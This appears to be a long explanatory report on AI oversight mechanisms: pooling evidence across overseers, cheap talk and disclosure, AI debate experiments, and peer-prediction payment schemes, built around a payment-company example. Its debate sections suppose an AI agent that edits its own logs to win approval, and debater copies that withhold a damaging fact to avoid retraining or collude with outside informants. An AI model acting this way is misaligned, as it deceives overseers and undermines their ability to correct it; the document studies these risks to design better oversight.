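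Shared evidence can distort a verdict even when no overseer copies another. Suppose the three payment overseers all see the same public signal, "harmful", and each also sees its own private signal, "harmless". Every signal is right two times in three. Each overseer's two signals cancel out, so each reports a 50% probability of harm, and the average is 50%. But this average counts the public signal three times. If it is counted once, there are three "harmless" signals and one "harmful" one, and the pooled probability of harm is 20%. To avoid this error, the company can ask for separate reports on the shared and private evidence, and have a program count the shared part once.

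Public evidence can have too much influence in a market for a different reason. In *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*, Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020) had groups of about 15 traders exchange a certificate worth either 10 or nothing. Traders could buy private signals that were right 80% of the time. In some versions, everyone also received a free signal.

| Free signal | Approximate accuracy of final prices |
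|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Public, right 80% of the time | 70% |
| Public, right 70% of the time | 80% |
| The same signal for everyone, right 80% of the time, but traders don't know it is the same | 90% |

Prices were less accurate because traders knew that everyone had seen the same signal. Traders bought fewer private signals when they had a free one, but their combined signals were still enough to identify the certificate's value in nearly every market. They also bought fewer signals in the last version than in the second, yet prices were more accurate in the last. Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues suggest that informed traders bid close to the price they expected uninformed traders to accept, which depended on the public signal. The evidence is limited because only two groups of traders took part in each version.

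The earlier advice to show evidence to every trader still holds if all the evidence can be public. But if some must stay private, publishing the rest can lead traders to neglect the private part. Overseers who answer a poll and are rewarded for accuracy don't have to guess what anyone else will pay, so they lack this reason to neglect private evidence. Rewarding them for agreeing with the panel would restore it.

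### Why InfoDelphi did not suffer like HiddenBench

Splitting the evidence drastically reduced accuracy on HiddenBench but caused no measurable loss in InfoDelphi. The main difference is that InfoDelphi's program gave every cited document to the whole panel, whereas HiddenBench's agents had to mention the facts themselves and often didn't.

The evidence also differed from the facts in a hidden profile. News articles about one event often repeat or support one another, so losing one may matter little. A random split worked nearly as well, which suggests that few of these questions depended on a rare combination of documents.

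InfoDelphi could still fail on the account 99 case, because the code reader has no reason to cite an exemption that looks ordinary, and the other readers never see a document that no one cites. Ranking documents by the words they share with the question wouldn't reliably help, because a comment about test accounts may share none with a question about harm.

A designer who can show all the evidence to every overseer should therefore do so, but only after the overseers have committed to their first verdicts. Splitting the documents at first gives some of them an independent reading, and sharing them afterwards lets overseers combine evidence from different documents. Overseers should share all the documents at that stage, or at least the lists of findings described earlier.

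### Specialists who can only rule things out

Sometimes the work is already divided because experts know different things. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy when each human expert understands only one of the possible answers.

Suppose an AI system assigns each failed payment to one of four causes: a code fault, a data error, fraud or a network failure. For each case, the company picks one of four specialists at random and asks only whether the cause lies in that person's field. If the fraud specialist says no, the company can rule out fraud but still doesn't know which of the other three causes is correct.

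If the system is right 70% of the time, a third of its mistakes will land on the option that the specialist ruled out. That is 10% of cases, so it avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time. The company can work backwards from that figure. With K options, and q as the share of the system's answers that avoid the ruled-out option,

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Here that gives 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. But to match the precision of a given number of full answers, the company needs 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many partial ones, or about 3.9 times as many in this example.

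The method estimates how often a system is right over many cases, so it can't show whether a particular change is harmful. It also depends on specialists being able to rule out their own option correctly. In the account 99 case, the code specialist would see an ordinary exemption and wrongly rule out a code fault.

### Overlapping assignments for the payment company

For the payment company, a sensible compromise is to give each overseer two of the three sources. One reads the code and the logs, another the logs and the messages, and the third the messages and the code. Every source then has two readers, and every pair of sources has one overseer who sees both. The overseer who reads the code and the logs could connect the exemption for account 99 with the real payment before the overseers talk to each other.

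The overlap also protects against a faulty overseer. The table shows how likely the panel is to notice both the exemption and the payment if each overseer has an independent 10% chance of finding nothing in its sources.

| Each overseer reads | Source readings | Panel notices both facts | One overseer notices both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 3 | 81% | 0% |
| Two sources | 6 | 98% | 90% |
| All three sources | 9 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

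Having each overseer read two sources instead of one gives most of the protection but doubles the reading. If the overseers are copies of one model that always fail on the same cases, the panel notices both facts 90% of the time in all three arrangements, so extra reading doesn't help. The two overseers that read each source should therefore be models that make different mistakes.

After giving their first verdicts, the overseers should exchange their evidence but not their probabilities. In the second round, the contractor who can't see the logs can read the code and the messages, and the other two overseers can read everything. This exchange matters most when the harm depends on facts from all three sources, because no overseer sees all three in the first round.

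## Informants who want a particular answer, and AI debate

In most of the experiments so far, participants earned more when they or their group got the answer right. The main exceptions were the market manipulators, who wanted a high price. An oversight panel may also depend on an informant who prefers one verdict. The AI agent that rewrote the payment software has more information about the change than any overseer, and its goal may be to get the company to approve the change.

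How much the company can learn from such an informant depends on what the company can check. The agent's assurance that the change is safe is cheap talk, because nobody can check it. The server logs allow verifiable disclosure, but if the agent could have edited them, they are little more reliable than its assurance.

### What cheap talk can convey

An agent that wants the verdict "harmless" regardless of the truth will always say "harmless", so its statement carries no information. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that cheap talk can convey some information when the speaker's and listener's interests partly agree.

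Suppose the risk of a change is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the agent knows it. The company wants to estimate the risk correctly, but the agent wants the estimate to be 10 points too low. If the company believed any exact number the agent reported, the agent would report 10 less than the true risk.

The company can still believe a vaguer report. Suppose the agent may say only "below 70" or "above 70", and the company responds with an estimate of 35 or 85, the middle of each range. If the true risk is exactly 70, the agent wants an estimate of 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so it has no preference between the reports. It prefers 35 if the risk is lower and 85 if the risk is higher, so it tells the truth, but the company learns only the range. With this bias, the agent would not report truthfully if there were three ranges. If the agent wanted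 the estimate to be 25 or more points too low, the company could not believe any report.

Cai and Wang (2006) tested the theory in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. Informants revealed more about the truth than even the theory's most informative equilibrium predicts, and the people they advised relied on the messages more than the theory predicts. Average earnings were still very close to the prediction. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar honesty among participants in Taiwan, both in a game with five possible states and in a simpler one with three.

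This extra honesty came from people, who may dislike lying or may not think through how to profit from it. Training could make an AI system more or less honest than these people, so an overseer should not count on the same honesty from it. The extra trust is a weakness either way, because a less honest informant could exploit it.

### Why silence should be bad news

In theory, verifiable evidence should work much better. Milgrom (1981) showed that an informant who can't forge evidence may reveal nearly all of it, because others interpret silence as bad news.

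Suppose the agent's change has a test score from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and a higher score makes approval more likely. The agent can show the score or hide it. If agents with every score hid it, the company would assume an average of 3, so agents with a 4 or 5 would do better to show theirs. The hidden scores would then average 2, so an agent with a 3 would show its score too. That would leave 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so an agent with a 2 would also show its score. Only an agent with a 1 has no reason to show its score, so the company can infer that a hidden score is a 1. Economists call this argument *unravelling*.

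In the laboratory, the process stops early. Jin, Luca and Martin found in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) that informants disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected others to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many of the people deciding were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback.

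In the example, a company that treats a missing score as 2.5 gives agents a reason to hide a score of 1 or 2. The hidden scores then average 1.5, so the company overrates these changes by one point on average. A company that rarely learns whether its verdicts were right gets little feedback that might correct this. It could instead adopt a fixed rule of treating a missing record as the worst possible one.

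That rule is only fair if the company knows the record exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody ran the test, and that untested changes are as good as the rest on average. Even a company that reasons perfectly should then rate silence at about 2.6, because most silent agents have nothing to show. Agents with a 1 or a 2 can hide among them. The company can prevent this by running the test itself, or by having a separate system record every test.

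### Informants with opposite interests

Milgrom and Roberts (1986) considered informants who want opposite verdicts. Suppose a second model gains when the company rejects a change, and both models can see all the test results. The payment agent shows the tests that the software passed, and the second model shows the ones it failed. The company therefore sees every result, even if it infers nothing from what either model leaves out.

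This works only if the informant who would benefit from a fact knows it and sees why it matters. An opponent who had read only the logs would have no reason to mention the payment to account 99. An opponent who had also read the code, and who gained by finding fault, would have a reason to look for a connection between the code and the logs.

When informants can offer only cheap talk, two opposed claims about a single question may leave the company undecided. Battaglini (2002) showed that the company can do better when there are two questions. Suppose it wants to know both the risk and the cost of a change. The finance team exaggerates the cost but has no stake in the risk, while the security team exaggerates the risk but has no stake in the cost. The company can ask finance about the risk and security about the cost, since neither team gains by lying about the question it is asked.

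In theory, the company can also recover the truth when both informants have a stake in both questions, but it must then compare their reports. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) tested this prediction with 249 students at New York University. The truth was a point on each of two circles. Two informants saw both points, and each recommended a point on each circle. A third person saw only the recommendations and chose the final points. Everyone knew how far, and in which direction, each informant wanted the final points to be from the true ones.

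In the hardest version, informant X wanted the choice to be 45° too low on circle A and 45° too high on circle B, while informant Y wanted it to be 45° too high on both. Suppose the truth is 100° on both circles, and X exaggerates by 30° on each and Y by 50°. X then recommends 70° on circle A and 130° on circle B, and Y recommends 150° on both.

On circle A they exaggerate in opposite directions and their recommendations are 80° apart, so their exaggerations add up to 80°. On circle B they exaggerate in the same direction and Y's recommendation is 20° higher, so Y has exaggerated by 20° more. Y must therefore have exaggerated by 50° and the other by 30°, and removing these amounts gives 100° on both circles.

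The table shows how much of the available information people recovered. A score of 100% means they always chose the true points, and 0% means they did no better than choosing at random.

| Informants' biases | Information recovered | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Each has no stake in one circle | 77% | 23% |
| Both have a stake in both circles, to different degrees | 57% | 0.2% |
| Both have an equal stake in both circles | 40% | 0% |

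People did well when they could follow a different informant on each circle. Otherwise they treated the circles as separate problems and ignored what they could learn about one from the other. When the informants leaned in opposite directions, people took something like an average, and their choices were only about 3° too high on average, although individual choices varied widely. When both leaned the same way, people corrected too little for the exaggeration, and their choices were 19° to 26° too high on average. The informants' own inconsistency explains at most half of the lost information. Giving people 15 final practice rounds of choosing instead of five made no substantial difference.

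*Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2011) reported better results with an easier task, which had two questions with two possible answers each. People identified the truth significantly more often with two informants than with one.

Where possible, an overseer should therefore split a decision into questions on which at least one informant has no stake. Otherwise, a program should compare the reports, since the arithmetic is simple but people don't do it. Both approaches require the overseer to know each informant's bias. The experimenters told the students what the biases were, but nobody can tell a company the biases of the AI model it relies on.

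### Debate as a contest between informants

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed *AI debate*, which relies on opposed informants. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, a person or another model, picks the winner. Training rewards the models for winning. The hope is that telling the truth will be the best way to win, because an opponent can expose a lie.

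Debate could also turn a long task into a short one. Suppose a model gives a false total for 1,024 payments. Its opponent asks for the totals of the first and second halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them is false, and the opponent challenges a false one. After ten such steps a single payment remains, and the judge can look it up. This works only if the opponent knows which half is wrong and the judge can check the last step.

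Early tests compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question that model. Khan and co-authors (2024) used a reading test in which the debaters had the whole text and the judge saw only short quotations that a program had verified. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. They also agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate because the experimenters told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half of the time. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), many of the judge's mistakes in an earlier experiment with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

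*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but this is a weak test, since a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time. Debate gave a clear advantage over judges answering without help only on the reading tasks, where the judge could not see the article. Judges who could read the article did better than those who saw a debate about it. On the other tasks, where everyone had the same information, debate helped a little or not at all.

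Kenton and colleagues also had the model argue for the answer it believed. In consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the model was right or wrong. In debate, they were slightly less accurate than in consultancy when the model was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

### Critics of code and logic puzzles

More recent tests explain why debate sometimes helps a judge who can already see the whole problem. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a strong model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles. A second copy of the model then criticised or endorsed the solution. A weaker model, acting as judge, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution.

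The score in the next table gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. The last two columns show the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which it had checked the solution itself. In the first of these columns the judge saw only the solution, and in the second it also saw one message from the critic.

| Debaters and judge | Gain in score over consultancy | Judge checked, solution only | Judge checked, with critic |
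|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 78% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 94% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 61% | 25% |

In one successful case, the task was to build a tree (a branching network) whose subtree sizes added up to a given number. The solution accepted some totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge accepted the solution after finding that it worked on the examples supplied with the problem. The critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes must have a total of at least 5, so a request for a total of 3 should fail. The judge worked through this itself and rejected the solution.

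In one failed case, a program gave the wrong result for an input of zero, and the critic correctly identified the error. The judge wrote out a table of checks, but for zero it applied a special rule that was not in the code. It then rejected the critic's objection with high confidence.

Pairs gained only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the criticism instead of just summarising it. In the two pairs that did not gain, the judges checked much less often once they had a critic. The weakest judges were the least likely to check, so this problem may shrink as models improve.

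Later rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. In the pairs that gained, judges who saw only the critic's first message agreed in 94% to 99% of cases with judges who saw the full debate. A company could therefore ask for one criticism and save the cost of the replies. Replies might still be useful in training, which these experiments did not test.

The two conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank when the judge received simpler instructions, though it remained significant. The critic was a copy of the model that wrote the solution, so it probably missed some of the same mistakes.

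### When a few checks make things worse

An experiment with three invented worlds suggests that letting a judge make a few fact-checks can do more harm than good. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a page about each world and then debated questions about it, one arguing for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. The judge had not read the page, but could ask another copy of the model, which had the page, whether the text supported a particular statement. The table shows how often the judge chose the wrong answer.

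| Checks allowed | Judge as capable as the debaters | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

The figure for 20 checks comes from 39 debates, and each of the other figures comes from 318. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the stronger judge made more than four times as many mistakes with one check as with none.

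The stronger judge usually went wrong by checking a statement from the honest debater that was true in substance but not word for word. In one case it asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text said only that it had been paid, and the fact-checker answered "no", although the instructions allowed "not addressed". The judge then doubted a correct argument. The weaker judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and treated its truth as evidence for the rest of the argument.

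A fact-checker that returns the relevant passage would prevent many mistakes of the first kind, because the judge could see what the text says. To avoid the second kind, the judge should write down before each check how each possible answer would change its verdict, and skip the check if neither would.

The experiment did not include judges who answered without seeing a debate, so it doesn't show how much the debate helped. Some of the wrong answers may have been easy to spot without it.

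### Debaters who search for the judge's weaknesses

Training rewards debaters for convincing the judge, so over time they may find and exploit its mistakes. A recent version of an image experiment from the 2018 debate proposal lets researchers vary how hard the debaters try to convince the judge. The judge is a small neural network that must classify a picture, such as a handwritten digit, from only 4 of its 36 squares. The other parties are programs that see the whole picture and search for the squares that will most influence this particular judge. In consultancy, one program names a class and picks all four squares. In debate, an opponent picks two of them.

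When the experimenters trained the judge on random squares and then left it unchanged, a more thorough search made the consultant's answers 3% to 23% less accurate on all six sets of images. The consultant was finding squares that made a wrong class look right. Accuracy in debate stayed about the same however hard the programs searched, and with the most thorough search it was 5% to 23% higher than in consultancy.

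However, debate was never more than 3% better than a consultant that did not try to pick persuasive squares. It mainly helped by undoing the harm that the search for persuasive squares had caused.

But when the judge trained on the squares that the programs actually chose, consultancy did about as well as debate. On handwritten digits, for example, the judge was right 96% of the time with a consultant and 92% of the time in a two-turn debate with an opponent that only attacked the consultant's choice. A judge trained this way can learn that a consultant always shows its best evidence, so weak evidence means the consultant had nothing better. Many of the people in Jin and colleagues' experiment were not suspicious of silence in this way, but they did not get the repeated feedback that the judge learned from.

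A company should train its judges, or have them practise, on arguments from the debaters they will face, using cases with known answers. It should repeat this whenever the debaters change, because new debaters may find weaknesses in the judges that the earlier ones did not. A comparison between debate and consultancy also means little if the judge has had no such practice, since debate may do better only because the judge is inexperienced.

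### Judges who already believe the model

Human judges often come to a case believing that the AI system is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how this belief affects their judgment. They asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

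Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer without any research.

The research even made some errors harder to correct. On average, participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, including when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. But finding nothing is weak evidence if the search would probably have missed the error. Suppose a search exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts 75% confident in an answer should be 79% confident after finding nothing. Across all the wrong answers, average confidence should fall to 63%, because it drops to zero in one case in five, whereas the participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose.

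The lists did not help much because many of the suggestions were poor. A model can't reliably direct people to mistakes it hasn't detected, and for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that was closer to debate. In it, 192 people could question GPT-3.5 before answering, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. It also made them less confident in the model overall, and because the model was usually right, the final probabilities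 they gave to the answers were slightly less accurate. Similarly, debate helped Kenton and colleagues' AI judges most when the model was wrong.

The right choice then depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If the model is usually right, a company that wants the highest overall accuracy may do best to accept its answers. A company that mainly fears the rare harmful change should prefer a method that catches the model's errors, even if it also raises doubts about some good changes. That company's judges should record a verdict before they learn what the model concluded, as with overseers who review in turn.

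Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a leading model that simply chose an answer and argued for it. A company that tests debate should include that comparison.

### Evidence the judge lacks or has missed

Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that debate helps mainly when the debaters can show the judge evidence it doesn't have. But Elasky and colleagues' judges could see everything, and some still gained about 15 points because they had not thought of the input that would make the program fail. Debate seems to help when a debater can point to something that the judge has not seen or noticed but can check.

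A critic helps a judge because finding an error usually takes much longer than confirming it. If one of 1,000 payments is fraudulent, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. A critic who has read all 1,000 can point to the fraudulent one, so the judge has to check only that payment.

The payment company should therefore use a critic to direct the judge's attention even when the judge can read everything, and give the critic the same access. The critic should state its strongest objection and quote its evidence in the same checkable form as the earlier lists of findings. The judge should then do its own check and report the result before giving a verdict.

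Before relying on this method, the company should try it on past changes whose outcomes it knows, to find out whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting harmful changes and whether the judge checks the objections or just repeats them.

### When both debaters prefer silence

The argument for opposed informants assumes that every important fact helps one of them. This is reasonable if the debaters care only about winning, because a fact that hurts one side helps the other. The assumption fails if they also care about something else.

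Suppose both debaters are copies of the model that wrote the payment software, and both know that this model can edit its own logs. The debater arguing for "harmful" could use this fact to win. But the company might retrain or replace the model if it found out, and both debaters might want to avoid that.

Whether the debater reveals the fact then depends on how much it values winning and how much it would lose from the consequences. Say winning is worth 1 to each debater and revealing the fact would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 90%. The debater gains 0.4 by revealing it, so it will stay silent if it would lose more than that from the consequences. A reward of 3 for winning would raise the gain to 1.2, but the company doesn't know how large the reward must be, because it doesn't know how much the model cares about being retrained.

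None of the debate experiments described here gave both sides a reason to hide the same fact. The closest evidence is from the circles in Vespa and Wilson's experiment where both informants leaned the same way. People knew about this shared bias but corrected for it too little. A judge who doesn't know that the debaters share an interest would have no reason to correct for it.

UK AISI's open research questions include when debate fails. One strong candidate is when both debaters benefit from withholding the same fact. Having the judge assume that a withheld fact is unfavorable doesn't solve the problem, because the judge has to know which fact is missing. More rounds of debate would not help either, since neither debater has an incentive to mention it.

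The company could add an informant who does not share the debaters' interest, such as a model from another developer or a human auditor. It would have to keep this informant from making a deal with the debaters, which may be difficult if AI agents find ways to communicate. An outside informant may also lack the inside knowledge that makes the two copies useful.

Random checks do not depend on what either debater says. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how often a reviewer who checks randomly chosen parts of a claim will accept a false claim, whatever strategy the AI uses. The limit holds only if each check has a known chance of exposing an error.

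In the payment case, suppose that 20 of 1,000 log entries show signs of editing. A reader who examines 100 entries at random has an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, but only a 10% chance if there is only one to find. Reading more entries at random takes a lot of work, so the company should concentrate the extra checks on subjects where the debaters' interests coincide. For two copies of one model, these include what the model can do, what it has done in other cases, and whether anyone could have altered the records.

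## Rewarding effort and honesty when the true answer may never be known

Most laboratory participants are given their evidence, but the payment company's overseers have to gather theirs by reading log entries, which takes work whether or not they pick the entries at random. The company may also never learn whether a change was harmful. It therefore has to give the overseers a reason to read carefully and to report honestly, even when it can't check their reports against the true answer.

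### Why an accurate price discourages reading

In a market among overseers, some error has to remain in the price to reward whoever corrects it. If the price already reflected everything the overseers could find out, an overseer would gain nothing by reading the server logs instead of just looking at the price, and reading them takes effort. No overseer would read the logs, so the price couldn't reflect what is in them. This is the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox, named after two economists who argued in 1980 that prices cannot fully reflect information that is costly to gather.

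With the stakes and logarithmic market that Galanis used, an overseer that learned the truth for certain could expect to earn £69 if the price started at 50%. If earlier traders had already moved the price to a well-founded 95%, the expected profit would fall to £20. If a full reading cost £20, an overseer would have no reason to do one beyond that point, even though the likelier answer would still be wrong one time in 20.

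### People buy more evidence than they can use

Sunder (1992) auctioned information to traders in an open market, and the price of the information quickly fell to zero, as the paradox suggests. In later experiments, people mostly bought too much information. In *An experimental analysis of information acquisition in prediction markets* (Page and Siemroth, 2017), informed traders lost money on average after paying for their information, and these losses did not shrink over time. But the extra purchases brought prices closer to the true value, which helped anyone relying on the market.

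Page and Siemroth compare this overbuying to contests in which competitors together spend more than the prize is worth. But competition can't be the whole explanation, because Szkup and Trevino (2026) found persistent overbuying both among people deciding alone and among people whose results depended on one another.

Markets can also be inaccurate when traders buy too much information. In *Information (Non)Aggregation in Markets with Costly Signal Acquisition*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2017) varied the cost of signals across six versions of a market with 240 participants. Participants paid more for signals than they gained from them in trading profits, yet prices did not match the asset's value. They bought fewer signals when they learned that others were buying.

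In *Costly Information Acquisition in Decentralized Markets*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and Yang (2017) had people trade in private pairs instead of in an open market. A coin toss determined the value of a stock. Some of the 14 to 18 people in each session received a sample of nine balls, drawn from an urn in which two thirds of the balls matched the coin. The others had a $2 allowance to bid for a sample. Bids averaged $1.24 and, unlike the bids in Sunder's auctions, did not collapse. Informed traders earned about $1.65 more from trading than uninformed ones, but the cost of the samples cancelled the advantage.

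Asparouhova and colleagues attribute the result to private trading, since evidence spreads more slowly when nobody else sees a deal. But they ran no open market of their own for comparison, and each round ended after two trading periods, so the evidence had little time to spread either way. People also bid more when few others had samples ($1.32) than when most did ($1.08), although the experiment's underlying theory predicted the opposite.

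As in the cascade experiments, people gathered evidence even when the rewards did not justify the effort. AI overseers may not do the same, so it is safer for a company to assign each source to particular overseers and check which files they opened. The company should also avoid telling overseers how many others are reading the same source. It still needs some way to reward careful work, because an overseer can open a file and barely look at it.

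### Paying two overseers to agree

In the earlier example, 10 changes in 1,000 are harmful, and each overseer independently catches two thirds of them but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Two overseers read each change. The company can't find out who was right, so it pays each of them £1 whenever their verdicts match.

If both always say "harmless" without reading anything, they earn £1 each on every change. A lone "harmful" verdict earns nothing, so neither can do better by switching, and this is an equilibrium. Two honest overseers would earn only 90p each. Honesty is not an equilibrium, because an overseer that finds something harmful still expects an honest colleague to say "harmless" 88% of the time, and therefore earns more by saying "harmless" too. Rewards for conformity caused a similar problem when overseers decided in sequence.

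*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, adjusts the payments so that each overseer can expect to earn the most by being honest if the other is honest too. When an overseer has a "harmful" finding, the chance that an honest colleague will report harm is 12.3%, compared with 5.2% otherwise. The company can use this difference by paying £10 when both say "harmful" and £1 when both say "harmless". The table shows an overseer's expected earnings under these payments if its colleague is honest.

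| What the overseer found | If it says "harmful" | If it says "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | £1.23 | £0.88 |
| Harmless | £0.52 | £0.95 |

Honest reports now earn the most in both rows. But two overseers that always say "harmful" would each earn £10 on every change, about ten times as much as two honest overseers would.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) points out that early schemes often had this flaw. Later schemes try to remove it by comparing reports across many cases. In a simple version, the company pays £1 when two verdicts on the same change match and deducts £1 when two verdicts on different changes match. Overseers that always give the same verdict then earn nothing. But honest overseers earn less than 1p per change, because harm is so rare that verdicts on different changes usually match too. Two overseers that called every odd-numbered change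 harmful would earn 50p per change, because they would match every time on the same change and only half the time on different ones. Yet their verdicts would reveal nothing about harm.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Another approach asks people for their answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outnumbered.

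Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. The majority says yes in both cases. People who know these rates but not the answer will predict something between 60% and 90%. If the true share is 60%, "no" has more support than people predicted, and this *surprisingly popular* answer is the right one. We can measure the surprise with

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

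If 60% of people say "yes" but people predict on average that 75% will, "yes" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, and "no" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. Prelec's 2004 *Bayesian truth serum* pays people for this score and for accurate predictions. In theory, people do best by being honest if others are honest too.

Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted nearly even splits, so few answers could be surprising. Weighting votes by confidence was less effective, and they prove that it can't always work by constructing two questions with the same votes and the same confidence but opposite right answers.

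The rule could help when only a few overseers are likely to spot a fault. If 40% of a large panel says "harmful" when the members expected 20%, the company should take the minority seriously. With three overseers, the shares are too coarse for this comparison. The rule also doesn't help in the account 99 case, where all three overseers say "harmless" and have no reason to expect any other answer.

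### What people did when paid by peer prediction

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people settle on the honest equilibrium. In their game, each player secretly received an M&M or a gummy bear from a randomly chosen house and told a clown which it was. One type of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%. The same three or four online workers played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could see one another's past claims but not talk. The experimenters ran about 100 games under each of four payment rules.

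| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are honest | Pay if all claim the same sweet | Games that settled on fixed claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match another player, with more for M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46%, on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| Match another player, same pay for either sweet | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Any player gains by breaking unanimity | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5% | none |
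| Unanimity pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

The last two rules stopped players from coordinating on one sweet but did not make them honest. Many players seem to have answered more or less at random because the rules were hard to understand. By contrast, when 411 people received a flat $0.90 per round, two thirds told the truth in every round.

The flat-pay players also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the payment rule may not explain the whole difference. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that reporting a sweet takes almost no effort, and that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium. A real surveyor would probably encourage honesty. Peer prediction has done better elsewhere. Garcin and Faltings (2014), in *Swissnoise*, found that it performed about as well as prediction markets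 in online polls. John and colleagues (2012) found that psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when paid according to the truth serum, though nobody could check the admissions.

Gao and colleagues' results are still a warning for AI overseers, because people needed several rounds to find a profitable pattern without talking, but copies of one model might all choose the same pattern in the first round.

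### Settling a market on its last forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay forecasters even if the true answer is never known. Forecasters give their forecasts one at a time, after seeing all the earlier ones. After each forecast, there is a fixed probability that the market ends. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns money according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final one.

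For example, if an overseer raises the forecast from 50% to 70% and the market ends at 90%, its score is 0.9 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.25. An overseer that copies the previous forecast scores zero. The last forecast stands in for the truth because the last forecaster has the most information. Other forecasters must come between the overseer and the last one, because an overseer scored against the next forecast could gain by misleading the next forecaster.

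Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough forecasters come between an overseer and the final forecast. If signals are right two times in three, about 12 more forecasters are needed to halve the proof's upper limit on how far one overseer can expect to sway that forecast. Most oversight panels have fewer than 12 members. The proof also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and that the signals are independent once the truth is known. Copies of a model that make the same mistakes violate the second assumption, and so does complementary evidence such as the two payment prefixes.

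*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of ordinary markets that settle on their own closing price, because such a market is a bubble with no underlying value. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which researchers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so its success is weak evidence about how a market would perform if traders knew there would be no results.

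### What payment means for a model

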